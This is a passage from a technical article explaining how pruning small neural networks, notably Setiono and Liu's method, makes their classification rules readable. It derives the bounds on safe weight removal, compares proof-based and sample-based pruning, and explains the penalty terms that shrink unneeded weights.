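# Pruning a trained neural network so that its classification rules can be read

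## Why remove connections from a network in order to understand it?

Pruning is the removal of connections or units from an artificial neural network during or after training. Engineers mostly prune to make a network smaller or faster, but some researchers have done it to understand how a network classifies. A network with hundreds of connections can classify almost perfectly even though its owner has no idea which facts about a case determined the answer. If all but about a dozen connections can be removed, a person may be able to trace the rest and write them down as a few if-then rules.

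Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu, computer scientists at the National University of Singapore, developed a method of this kind in the 1990s for small networks that sort records into classes. The method is magnitude-based, meaning that it uses the size of the weights to choose which connections to remove. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) wrote that people regard neural networks as black boxes, even though they generally predict better than decision trees (classifiers built as a sequence of simple questions). They attributed this view to the lack of a proper technique for extracting the rules, which their method was meant to provide. Their explanation is optimistic because it assumes that a trained network contains rules short enough to be useful.

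### A network with one hidden layer

A classifier uses a description of a case to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes. *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 2017; first presented in 1995) works through an example with artificial data. Each record describes a person by nine attributes, including salary, age, make of car and size of loan, and the classifier has to put the person in Group A or Group B. The rule that produced the labels uses only age and salary. For instance, someone under 40 belongs to Group A if their salary is between 50,000 and 100,000. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the labels of 1,000 records, without any information about the rule.

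The network has *n* inputs, *h* hidden units and *m* outputs, one output for each class. Every input has a connection to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit has a connection to every output. Each connection carries a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. Write $w_{j\ell}$ for the weight from input $\ell$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_{pj}$ for the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $p$. Hidden unit $j$ adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold $\tau_j$, and passes the result through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

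$$\alpha_j = \tanh\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} w_{j\ell}\,x_\ell - \tau_j\right)$$

The number $\alpha_j$ is the unit's activation. Each output does much the same with the activations, using the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

$$S_p = \sigma\left(\sum_{j=1}^{h} v_{pj}\,\alpha_j\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The network assigns each input to the class with the largest output. Removing a connection fixes its weight at zero, which permanently removes one term from one of the weighted sums the network computes.

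A network with *h* hidden units, each with *n* incoming and *m* outgoing connections, has *h*(*n* + *m*) connections. This total grows quickly. Lu and his co-authors divided the numeric attributes into intervals and coded all nine attributes as 86 inputs with values of 0 or 1, then added an input fixed at 1, whose weights serve as the thresholds. With four hidden units and two outputs, the formula gives 4 × (87 + 2) = 356 connections. (The paper gives 386, which looks like a mistake.) After pruning, 17 connections remained.

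A network with 17 connections is much easier to read than one with 356 because its hidden units have fewer inputs. A hidden unit with *n* binary inputs can receive up to 2ⁿ input patterns, and a complete description of the unit has to cover them all. Lu and colleagues warned that the rules could be long even for seven inputs, which allow 128 patterns. Eighty-six inputs allow about 8 × 10²⁵. Most of those patterns cannot occur under the coding used. For example, six of the inputs represent salary, and only six of their 64 settings are valid. By a rough count, tens of millions of patterns still remain.

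In the full network, all four hidden units receive every input, and each unit feeds both outputs. The make of a person's car and the zip code therefore affect every activation, even though they have nothing to do with the true rule. This makes it impossible to interpret a single weight on its own. A large weight into a hidden unit may have little effect if the weights out of that unit are small, or if its other weighted inputs have already pushed its activation close to −1 or 1.

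The pruned network had three hidden units left, with four, two and five inputs. They can receive at most 16, 4 and 32 input patterns respectively, few enough to list in tables. Pruning made the problem smaller by reducing the number of connections into each unit. The total number of connections is only a rough guide to the number of patterns, since twenty connections into a single hidden unit allow about a million patterns, while twenty divided equally among five units allow only 16 per unit.

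Even after pruning, Lu and colleagues found their 17-connection network "still very difficult to articulate". An activation can take practically any value between −1 and 1, so the units do not behave like yes-or-no conditions. Pruning made it feasible to turn them into rules, but doing so still took further work.

### What pruning is for

The idea of pruning a network to understand it predates Setiono and Liu's method. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky complained that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo", because the number of units and connections hides whatever organisation there is. They proposed estimating how much each unit matters to the network's performance and removing the least relevant units. They hoped this would improve performance on new cases, speed up learning, and allow the network to be understood in terms of a small number of rules.

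Mozer and Smolensky wrote that someone who wants to understand a network may prefer a simple one that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on 100%. Pruning usually removes unneeded parts while preserving performance, but they were prepared to give up some correct answers for simplicity. In one of their toy problems, the natural cut would leave a simple rule that is correct for all but one of the 16 possible inputs.

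Most early work on pruning had aims other than understanding the network. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, expected better generalisation (performance on cases outside the training data), a need for fewer training examples, and more speed. The worry was that a network with too many weights would fit the accidents of its training set. Reed and Marks (1999), in the textbook chapter *Pruning Algorithms*, illustrated this with a network of 671 weights trained on 31 data points. It drew a contorted boundary between two classes that a nearly straight line could separate. With 659 of the weights removed, the boundary was much smoother. Reed and Marks added that a smaller network "may also be easier" to interpret, as a side benefit. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, listed rule extraction last among the purposes of pruning, after generalisation,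 simplicity, hardware and training speed, and promised it only "in some cases".

Today the most common reason to prune a network is to reduce the memory and bandwidth it needs. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, describes compression, which includes pruning, as the standard way to do this for large language models. Researchers have also returned to the older aim of making networks easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a search for parts of a language model small enough for a researcher to follow by hand, but cautions that the size of a part is only a proxy for how well anyone can understand it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for image classifiers, in which pruning made the weights more modular but not the computation.

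Which of these aims a pruner has determines when to stop. Cutting a million weights to a hundred thousand helps a company short of memory, but it hardly helps a person who hopes to read the network. Someone who cares about generalisation should stop when performance on unseen cases begins to suffer, whereas a reader may want to go on past that point. Lu and colleagues pruned further than accuracy alone would justify. They removed connections for as long as the network stayed above 90% accuracy on the training data, and they acknowledged that it had been more accurate before pruning. This is Mozer and Smolensky's trade-off again, with the minimum accuracy set in advance. Anyone who needed more accuracy could choose a higher threshold, at the risk of more complicated rules.

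### What "without losing accuracy" can mean

Lu and colleagues also said the purpose of pruning is to remove connections "without affecting the classification accuracy of the network". This is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 90%. The phrase is common in writing about pruning, where it is used for at least three different claims.

The Setiono and Liu procedure checks that training accuracy stays above a threshold. After each round of removals, it measures the share of training records that the network classifies correctly, and pruning ends when that share drops too low. In the example with salaries and ages, the pruned network classified 96.3% of the 1,000 training records correctly. The check takes little computation and guarantees a minimum training accuracy, but it allows accuracy to fall as far as the threshold and doesn't test the network on new records.

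**Unchanged accuracy on new data.** This is measured on records held back from training, and it can be higher or lower than training accuracy. The same pruned network classified all 1,000 of its test records correctly. It did worse on the training records, some of which random perturbation had probably moved across the true boundary. Le Cun and his co-authors cut an entire layer out of a network that recognised handwritten digits. Its mean squared error, which measures how far the outputs lie from their targets, rose tenfold on the training data and by half on new data. Yet the network misclassified a smaller share of the test digits, so whether it lost accuracy depends on the measure used.

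Pruning can change a network's answers on individual cases without changing its accuracy, if it corrects as many answers as it spoils. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of cases may agree on every case or disagree on as many as 10% of them. Hassibi and Stork matched a 39-weight network on a small artificial benchmark with a network of only four weights. Both scored 93.4% on the training data and 97.2% on the test data. These equal scores do not establish that the two networks gave the same answer on every case, though they may well have.

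A compressed model can match its original's accuracy while getting different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed language model and its original, each on one test. In 145 of them, the two had exactly the same accuracy, yet a median of 7.2% of answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. These models were quantised, meaning that their weights were stored less precisely, and none was pruned, so the figures don't measure how many answers pruning changes.

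*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), a study of image classifiers, introduced a way to count the cases on which pruning changes a network's answer. The experimenter trains many pruned and many unpruned copies of a network, finds each group's most common answer for each case, and lists the cases on which the two groups differ. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, did this for text, with thirty copies in each group. They trained one of their networks, the language model BERT, to judge whether film reviews were favourable. When magnitude-based pruning with retraining had removed 20% of its weights, the majority answer changed on 3% of the test reviews. At 50% removal it changed on 10%, although for most of the pruning methods they tried, the loss of overall accuracy was still tolerable. Some of this disagreement would presumably appear between any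 two groups of thirty networks, pruned or not. But the affected texts tended to be longer and harder, and accuracy fell much further on them than on the test set as a whole.

Two of their examples, from a task about whether one sentence follows from another, show that pruning can both introduce and correct errors. Given a sentence about a woman painting a mural, the unpruned model correctly concluded that there is a woman painting, while the pruned model wrongly found a contradiction. Given a sentence about seven people rafting down a river, the unpruned model wrongly concluded that seven men and women are in a yellow boat, while the pruned model correctly judged that the sentence didn't provide enough information to tell.

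Pruning can change a network's answers for the better by correcting its mistakes. Someone who wants a good, short rule for sorting future records should therefore care about the rule's accuracy on new data, not whether it reproduces the original network's mistakes. But someone who already relies on a network may want to know why it rejected a particular application. Rules read from a pruned copy explain that decision only if the copy would also have rejected the application, and we can't tell whether it would have from its accuracy on old or new data.

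## Which connections can be removed without changing a correct classification?

The sizes of a network's weights are sometimes enough to prove that removing a connection will not change how the network classifies a case. Lu and colleagues used two such tests, one for connections into the hidden units and one for connections out of them, and stated both without deriving them. Goh and Abidi (1999), in *Re-visiting Backpropagation Network Optimization*, attribute the tests to Setiono's *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks* (1997). The derivation is short and shows exactly when the guarantee no longer holds.

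### The margin that training has to leave

Each output has a target during training: 1 if the output belongs to the pattern's class, and 0 otherwise. The tests apply to patterns whose outputs all lie close to their targets. The error tolerance $\eta_1$ sets how close:

$$|S_p - t_p| \le \eta_1 \quad \text{for every output } p$$

With $\eta_1 = 0.35$, the right output is at least 0.65 and every other output is at most 0.35. The removal tolerance $\eta_2$ is the largest further change in an output that removing one connection may cause. In the worst case, the right output falls by $\eta_2$ while a wrong one rises by $\eta_2$. They end up at $1-\eta_1-\eta_2$ and $\eta_1+\eta_2$, and the right one is still larger as long as

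$$\eta_1 + \eta_2 < 0.5$$

With a larger $\eta_2$, pruning can remove more connections, but $\eta_1$ must then be smaller, so the network has to fit its training patterns more closely. Goh and Abidi found that roughly equal values of $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ gave the best balance between training time and the number of connections removed.

### Deriving the two bounds

Removing the connection from input $\ell$ to hidden unit $j$, which has weight $w_{j\ell}$, affects output $p$ through four steps.

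1. The hidden unit's weighted sum loses the term $w_{j\ell}x_\ell$. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the sum changes by at most $|w_{j\ell}|$.
2. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is never more than 1, so the activation also changes by at most $|w_{j\ell}|$.
3. The activation reaches the output multiplied by $v_{pj}$. The output's weighted sum therefore changes by at most $|v_{pj}w_{j\ell}|$.
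4. The slope of the sigmoid is $S_p(1-S_p)$, which peaks at 1/4 when the output is 0.5. The output itself changes by at most a quarter of the change in its sum.

Together these give

$$|\Delta S_p| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,|v_{pj}\,w_{j\ell}|$$

The change has to stay within $\eta_2$ at every output, so the connection can go if

$$\max_p |v_{pj}\,w_{j\ell}| \le 4\eta_2$$

The argument for a hidden-to-output connection is shorter. Removing it takes the term $v_{pj}\alpha_j$ out of one output's sum and leaves the other outputs as they were. The hyperbolic tangent keeps $\alpha_j$ between −1 and 1, whatever the inputs are, so the sum changes by at most $|v_{pj}|$ and the output by at most a quarter of that. The connection can go if

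$$|v_{pj}| \le 4\eta_2$$

Goh and Abidi describe the tests as a first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates a change by multiplying the step size by the slope at the starting point. This estimate can be too low because the slope may increase along the way. Using the steepest slope anywhere on the curve instead turns the estimate into a strict bound.

Goh and Abidi also considered hidden units that use the sigmoid instead of the hyperbolic tangent. The slope in step 2 is then at most 1/4, and the limit on the product rises from $4\eta_2$ to $16\eta_2$. They expected sigmoid networks to be easier to prune, and this was true on two small data sets, of 24 and 625 cases, though not by a factor of four. For a given function, however, the higher limit doesn't allow more connections to be removed. Since $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$, a tanh network can be rewritten with sigmoid hidden units by doubling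 all the weights and adding a constant to each output's sum. Every product becomes four times as large, as does the limit, so the same input-to-hidden connections meet the condition for removal. The difference Goh and Abidi saw presumably arose because training produced different weights for the two kinds of unit.

### An example

If $\eta_1 = 0.35$ and $\eta_2 = 0.1$, their sum is 0.45 and the limit is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Suppose a connection with $w = 0.3$ leads into a hidden unit whose largest outgoing weight is $v = 1.2$. The product of the two weights is 0.36, which is below the limit, so the connection can be removed, and no output changes by more than 0.09. An output for the correct class that starts at 0.65 stays at 0.56 or above, and an output for a wrong class that starts at 0.35 stays at 0.44 or below. The outgoing connection has to stay because its weight of 1.2 is above the limit.

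The actual change is usually smaller than the bound. If removing the connection lowers the hidden unit's sum from 0.3 to 0, where the hyperbolic tangent is steepest, the output falls from 0.65 to about 0.57. If the sum falls from 1.3 to 1.0, where the curve is flatter, the output falls only to about 0.62.

### Why the product is a better test than the weight

An input-to-hidden weight $w$ of 0.3 is dangerous to remove if the outgoing weight is 4, because their product, 1.2, is enough to take an output from 0.65 to about 0.36. A weight of 2 is harmless to remove if no weight out of its hidden unit is larger than 0.15, because the product is at most 0.3. Pruning by the size of $w$ alone would remove the first connection and keep the second.

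A more basic problem with judging a connection by $w$ alone is that weights can be rescaled without changing the network's answers. This is easiest to see in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU, including its threshold, and halving all the weights out of it leaves every answer unchanged but changes which weights are small. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, avoid this problem by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output. They score a connection by adding the absolute products for all the paths that use it. With one hidden layer, an input-to-hidden connection scores $\sum_p |v_{pj}w_{j\ell}|$. Setiono's test uses the same products but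 takes the largest over the outputs instead of adding them.

Gonon and colleagues tried this score on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights. When they removed between 10% and 80% of the weights and retrained, ranking by path products and ranking by weight size gave the same test accuracy. They then repeated the test after rescaling the units at random, which does not change the network's function. Ranking by path products still selected the same connections, but ranking by weight size selected different ones and test accuracy fell a long way. For the tanh units in Setiono's networks, rescaling preserves the function only approximately, and only when the input sums are small enough for the tanh curve to be nearly straight.

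### Where the guarantee stops

The bound on how far an output can move holds for every input in the permitted range. But a correct classification is guaranteed to survive only if there is also enough margin, and some training patterns have too little. For example, a pattern with outputs of 0.55 for the right class and 0.40 for the wrong one is classified correctly, but the output for the right class is 0.45 away from its target. Removing a connection that moves each output by 0.09 could change them to 0.46 and 0.49, and the pattern would then be misclassified. The guarantee doesn't apply to patterns the network already misclassifies, though removing a connection may correct them.

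Training does not guarantee that the outputs for a new record will lie within $\eta_1$ of 0 or 1, but anyone can check the margin once the network has produced them. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, and removing a connection moves each by at most 0.09, the classification cannot change. It may still be wrong, even when the outputs are close to 0 and 1.

The first step of the derivation assumed inputs between −1 and 1. The 0-or-1 inputs in the example with salaries and ages satisfy this, and so does the fixed input of 1 that supplies the thresholds, but raw numbers often don't. Suppose the connection with $w = 0.3$ and $v = 1.2$ carried an age of 60 in years. Removing it would change the hidden unit's sum by 18, enough to move the activation from nearly 1 to nearly −1, and the output could fall from 0.65 to about 0.14. The product is still 0.36, but passing the test no longer guarantees that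 the classification stays correct. If the inputs can be as large as $M$, the limit on the product must be lowered to $4\eta_2/M$.

The most serious gap is that each test assumes all the other connections stay in place, but a pruning procedure that removes every connection that passes may remove dozens at a time. Kamruzzaman and Islam (2010) use the same two tests in *An Algorithm to Extract Rules from Artificial Neural Networks* and acknowledge that removing several connections together gives up the guarantee of equal accuracy. They add that in their experiments many weights could be removed at once without harm. This is encouraging, but they observed it in particular networks, and the bound does not imply it.

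### A bound for several removals

The derivation extends to any number of removals. If several connections into the same hidden unit go, the changes in its sum add up to at most the total of their $|w|$. If the connections lead into different hidden units, the effects meet at the outputs and add up there. Either way, for a set $R$ of removed input-to-hidden connections,

$$|\Delta S_p| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{(j,\ell)\in R} |v_{pj}\,w_{j\ell}|$$

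Removing hidden-to-output connections into output $p$ adds their $|v_{pj}|$ values to the total. The joint test therefore compares the sum of the products with $4\eta_2$, whereas the original test compares each product with $4\eta_2$ separately.

Five connections with products of 0.36 each pass the individual test in the example above, but their products add up to 1.8, well over the limit of 0.4. An output of 0.65 corresponds to a weighted sum of about 0.62. If all five removals lower that sum, it can fall to about −1.18 and the output to about 0.23, which flips the class. The output can fall nearly that far, to 0.24, if the five connections lead into five different hidden units and each removal changes its unit's sum from 0.15 to −0.15. In practice some removals will raise the weighted sum and others will lower it, which is probably why Kamruzzaman and Islam could remove many connections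 at once.

Gonon and colleagues prove a version of the joint bound for ReLU networks of any depth. Removing connections changes the outputs by at most the sum of those connections' path scores, multiplied by the largest input or by 1, whichever is greater. Because of that last factor, the bound also holds for unscaled inputs. It has no factor of 1/4 because it applies to outputs that have not gone through a sigmoid.

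Under the joint bound, all removals share one small allowance. In the example with salaries and ages, pruning removed 339 of the network's 356 connections. If a single allowance of 0.4 had covered them all, the average product could have been at most about 0.0012. Lu and colleagues pruned in rounds and retrained after each one, which lets the network regain its margins. But retraining also changes the remaining weights, and neither bound covers those changes. The bounds therefore don't guarantee that the final 17-connection network still classifies as the original did, and the only evidence is the accuracy measured during pruning.

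### Why the bound is cautious for confident outputs

The bound uses a factor of 1/4, the sigmoid's slope at an output of 0.5, even though the slope at 0.9 is only 0.09. For an output of 0.9, the weighted sum is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the output stays above 0.5 until the sum has fallen by that amount. With $\eta_1 = 0.1$, though, $\eta_2$ has to be less than 0.4, so only products below 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 can pass the test.

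| Error tolerance $\eta_1$ | Limit from the 1/4 slope, $4(0.5-\eta_1)$ | Actual room before 0.5, $\ln\frac{1-\eta_1}{\eta_1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 4.60 |

The two limits are almost the same for outputs near 0.5. For outputs very close to 0 or 1, the limit based on the 1/4 slope allows less than half of the change that would be safe, because it can never exceed 2. The five removals that could flip a pattern at 0.65 are safe for a pattern at 0.9. Their total of 1.8 fails the 1/4-slope test, but they leave the correct output at 0.60 or higher.

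A sharper test leaves out the sigmoid. The sigmoid always increases, so the largest output is also the one with the largest weighted sum, and the classification depends only on the gap between the sums for the right class $c$ and a rival $k$. Removing one connection changes that gap by at most $|(v_{cj}-v_{kj})\,w_{j\ell}|$. If a hidden unit sends weights of 1.2 and 0.9 to the two outputs, removing a connection of 0.3 into it changes the gap by at most 0.09, because both sums move in the same direction. The original test would put the change at 0.36. The sharper test takes more arithmetic because it needs the gap for each pattern, but the gap is easy to compute.

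A simpler way to check the training patterns is to run the pruned network on them and see whether any classifications change. The bounds are quicker and also cover inputs that nobody has collected, but if the possible inputs are few enough to list, running the network can cover all of them too. The example with salaries and ages has tens of millions of valid patterns, which was a lot in 1995, but a present-day computer could run the original and pruned networks on all of them in minutes. Inputs that vary continuously, or images with hundreds of pixels, need another approach.

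### Removing only what has no effect

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that removes parts of a ReLU network without changing its output for any input in a chosen region. If a unit's weighted sum is negative for every input in the region, the unit always outputs zero, and the algorithm can delete it with all its connections, however large their weights. If the sum is never negative, the unit outputs the sum unchanged. When the weights into such a unit are a linear combination of the weights into others like it, the algorithm merges it into them and adjusts the weights that follow.

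To show that a unit never switches on, the algorithm looks for the largest value its sum can take. This is hard in later layers, where the sum depends on which earlier units are on, and a layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Serra and colleagues use a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables, here one for each unit, can only be 0 or 1. The solver can often stop early, because it only needs to find one input that switches the unit on or prove that the sum stays below zero.

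One test of the algorithm used networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Each network had two hidden layers. The analysis took about half a minute with 25 units per layer, under two minutes with 50, and between six and eight minutes with 100. The algorithm found nothing to remove in networks trained in the ordinary way. When training included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, at a strength that slightly improved accuracy, the networks shrank by 8% to 15%. With five times that penalty they shrank by 22% to 31%, but accuracy was one to two percentage points lower. The removal itself is lossless, so this drop came from training with the stronger penalty.

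Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, made the search much faster. They first run the training data through the network and exclude from the search every unit that is on for some inputs and off for others. A single optimisation then looks for inputs that put the remaining units into states not yet seen, until it proves that no such inputs remain. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this was typically 183 times as fast as the earlier method. They tested increasingly large networks until most digit classifiers of a given size exceeded a three-hour limit, reaching networks with five hidden layers of 100 units and networks with two layers of 800. With penalties that did not reduce accuracy, they could remove about 40% of the connections in digit classifiers and up to 56% in CIFAR-10 classifiers.

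Some of the connections that could be removed without changing a correct classification had very large weights. A procedure that removed the smallest weights first would have reached them only after removing about 99% of the network's connections. The removable connections evidently overlap with the small-weight connections but are not the same set.

The training data alone was a good guide to which units could be removed. If Serra and colleagues had skipped the proof and deleted every unit that seemed constant on the training set, they would have removed only about 1% more units than the test data justified. The proof matters to someone who needs certainty about every input, but it is less useful for reading the network, because the compression method deletes or merges whole units without removing individual connections into those that remain. After compression, each remaining unit in the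 first hidden layer of a digit classifier still receives all 784 pixels.

### Removing more, within a proven tolerance

Other researchers have pruned networks using formal verification, which proves statements about a program's behaviour for all permitted inputs. They tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019) describes a search for parts that never affect the output, which reduced these networks by up to 10% without retraining. In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) allowed the outputs to change within a set tolerance and reduced the same kind of network, which has 310 units, by up to 71%.

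Part of the gain came from substituting a straight line for a ReLU that hardly ever changes state. If a unit's sum lies between $-a$ and $b$, the best line differs from the ReLU by at most $ab/(2(a+b))$. For a sum between −0.1 and 2, that is less than 0.05. Once the unit is linear, the weights that follow can absorb it. Lahav and Katz caution that minimizing the error at each unit doesn't necessarily minimize it at the outputs.

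Lahav and Katz also define a weaker requirement, which lets the outputs change as long as the same output remains the largest. Setiono's tests have the same aim, but Lahav and Katz require it for every input, including those the network classifies with low confidence. A verifier checks this by searching for an input that the original and simplified networks would classify differently. If it proves that none exists, the simplified network assigns every input to the same class as the original does, including the inputs the original gets wrong.

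*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies verification to circuits, the small parts of a network that suffice to reproduce one of its behaviours. The method starts with the whole network and sets its components to zero one at a time. Each time, it gives the reduced network and the original the same input, and the component stays out only if a verifier proves that their outputs stay within a tolerance δ of each other throughout a region. The region is made up of small neighbourhoods around a batch of examples, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs but only a small part of all possible ones.

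For comparison, they ran the same search but checked sample inputs instead of using the proof. They found 100 circuits per data set with each method and counted how many stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Data set | Time per circuit, samples / proof | Components kept, samples / proof | Circuits that hold over the region, samples / proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 s / 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19% / 100% |
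| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.2 s / 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 | 47% / 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1 s / 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 | 28% / 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s / 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 | 10% / 100% |

The components are single units in the digit network. In the other networks they are convolutional filters, which are groups of units that detect the same local pattern. The 100% is expected because the method keeps only removals it can prove safe. The sampled circuits failed surprisingly often close to the examples used to find them, and preventing this took only a few extra components. But the proofs took thousands of times as long as sampling, and 3 to 50 minutes per circuit is a long time for networks of this size.

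A search that proves each removal safe may still not find the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with logical components, three of which compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The output is their exclusive-or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel out and the result is $x_2$. Removing either copy alone changes the output, so a search that tries one component at a time keeps both, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged. The same can happen in a tanh network if two hidden units have identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing ones. Connections may also be safe to remove individually but unsafe to remove together.

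### Comparing a retrained network with its original

Pruning for rules usually involves retraining, after which the original and pruned networks may share hardly any weights. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with a method that reasons directly about the difference between two networks, which gives much tighter results than analysing each network separately and subtracting. If separate analysis shows only that a unit's activation lies between 0 and 1 in each network, subtraction allows a difference anywhere from −1 to 1, even if the networks are identical. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example with two copies of one network and two inputs between 0 and 1. Tracking the difference from layer to layer gives exactly zero at the output, which proves the copies equivalent. The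 joint bound for several removals is a simple version of the same idea, since it tracks only what the removals change.

Teuber and colleagues also propose a guarantee based on the network's confidence, which can cover large parts of the input space, whereas earlier guarantees covered small neighbourhoods of chosen points. Like Setiono's condition on $\eta_1$, it does not cover cases that the network classifies with low confidence.

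A proof about the pruned network can also guarantee that the original classifies correctly. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses pruning to make a verification problem small enough to solve. If no output differs by more than τ between the two networks, the gap between the correct output and the largest other output differs by at most 2τ. So if the gap in the pruned network is proven to exceed 2τ throughout the region of inputs being verified, the original also classifies every input in that region correctly. Setiono's condition follows from the same arithmetic. The gap in his network is at least $1 - 2\eta_1$ before pruning, and one removal can shrink it by at most $2\eta_2$, so the classification stays correct if $\eta_1 + \eta_2 < 0.5$.

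The choice between a bound and a proof depends largely on the size of the network. Gonon and colleagues computed path scores for all 138 million weights of an image classifier in 61 milliseconds, while the exact methods of Serra and colleagues reached their three-hour time limit on networks with hundreds of units. Neither option is easy to apply to today's language models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, and the bound of Gonon and colleagues does not cover attention, the mechanism a language model uses to combine information from different words.

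## How does training make unneeded weights small?

Setiono's tests allow a connection to be removed only if its weight, or the product of two weights, is small. Ordinary training does little to make weights small. It starts with random weights, between −1 and 1 in Lu and colleagues' work, and changes them only to reduce the error on the training records. If an input is irrelevant to the answer, changing its weights hardly affects the error, so they tend to stay near their starting values.

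Inputs that merely correlate with the answer can end up with large weights. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with a single hidden unit on a task in which one input fully determined the answer. Two other, unneeded inputs had correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 with the answer. After training, their weights averaged 1.23 and 0.83, compared with 3.15 for the input that determined the answer. With $\eta_2 = 0.1$, the connection with weight 1.23 would pass Setiono's test only if the weight out of the hidden unit were below about 0.33. But in a network like Setiono's, a single hidden unit with an outgoing weight that small could only move the output between 0.42 and 0.58, which is too little for a confident classification.

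### The error being minimised

Lu and colleagues measured error by cross-entropy, which for *k* training records and *m* outputs is

$$E(w,v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\Big[t_{pi}\log S_{pi} + (1-t_{pi})\log(1-S_{pi})\Big]$$

An output $S$ with a target of 1 contributes $-\log S$ to the error, which is 0.43 when the output is 0.65, 0.11 when it is 0.9 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Because this contribution never reaches zero, a network that already classifies every record correctly can keep reducing its error by making its weights larger, whereas pruning needs the unneeded weights to be small.

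### A penalty in two parts

Setiono's solution was to add a penalty term $P$ to the error, so that training minimises $E + P$:

$$P(w,v) = \varepsilon_1\left(\sum_{j,\ell}\frac{\beta w_{j\ell}^2}{1+\beta w_{j\ell}^2} + \sum_{p,j}\frac{\beta v_{pj}^2}{1+\beta v_{pj}^2}\right) + \varepsilon_2\left(\sum_{j,\ell} w_{j\ell}^2 + \sum_{p,j} v_{pj}^2\right)$$

Both parts apply to both layers of connections. According to Setiono, the first part discourages unnecessary connections and the second keeps weights from growing too large.

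The first part of the penalty roughly counts the large weights. With $\beta = 10$, a weight of 0.1 adds $0.09\,\varepsilon_1$, while a weight of 2 adds $0.98\,\varepsilon_1$, and no weight can add more than $\varepsilon_1$. $\beta$ sets the size at which a weight begins to count as large. The penalty on a weight reaches half its maximum at $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, or about 0.32 here.

The slope of the penalty determines how hard training pushes a weight towards zero. Since $\beta w^2/(1+\beta w^2)$ equals $1 - 1/(1+\beta w^2)$, its derivative is

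$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\frac{\beta w^2}{1+\beta w^2} = \frac{2\beta w}{(1+\beta w^2)^2}$$

The derivative of the second part is $2\varepsilon_2 w$. The table gives both pushes as multiples of $\varepsilon_1$, using Goh and Abidi's values of $\beta = 10$ and $\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon_1/10{,}000$.

| Weight | Push from the first part | Push from the second part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.000002 |
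| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.00002 |
| 0.4 | 1.18 | 0.00008 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

The first part pushes a weight of 0.1 about 70 times as hard as a weight of 2. The push is strongest at $1/\sqrt{3\beta}$, or about 0.18. If a connection contributes nothing to the fit and its weight starts at 1, the weight shrinks slowly at first and then faster. Very close to zero, the push weakens in proportion to the weight, so the weight becomes tiny but never reaches zero, and pruning still has to remove the connection.

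The second part of the penalty resists growth more strongly than the first only for weights above about 5.6. It is needed there because the first part hardly changes. If an outgoing weight $v$ rises from 5 to 20, the first part rises by only $0.004\,\varepsilon_1$, and the second by about ten times as much. Large outgoing weights prevent incoming connections from passing the removal test. With $\eta_2 = 0.1$, an incoming connection passes only if the product of its weight and the outgoing weight is at most 0.4, so an outgoing weight of 20 protects every incoming connection whose weight is above 0.02. Lu and colleagues called it "imperative" to stop the weights from getting too large for this reason. The penalty helps only indirectly, since it acts on each weight separately and the test depends on a product.

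### Other penalties

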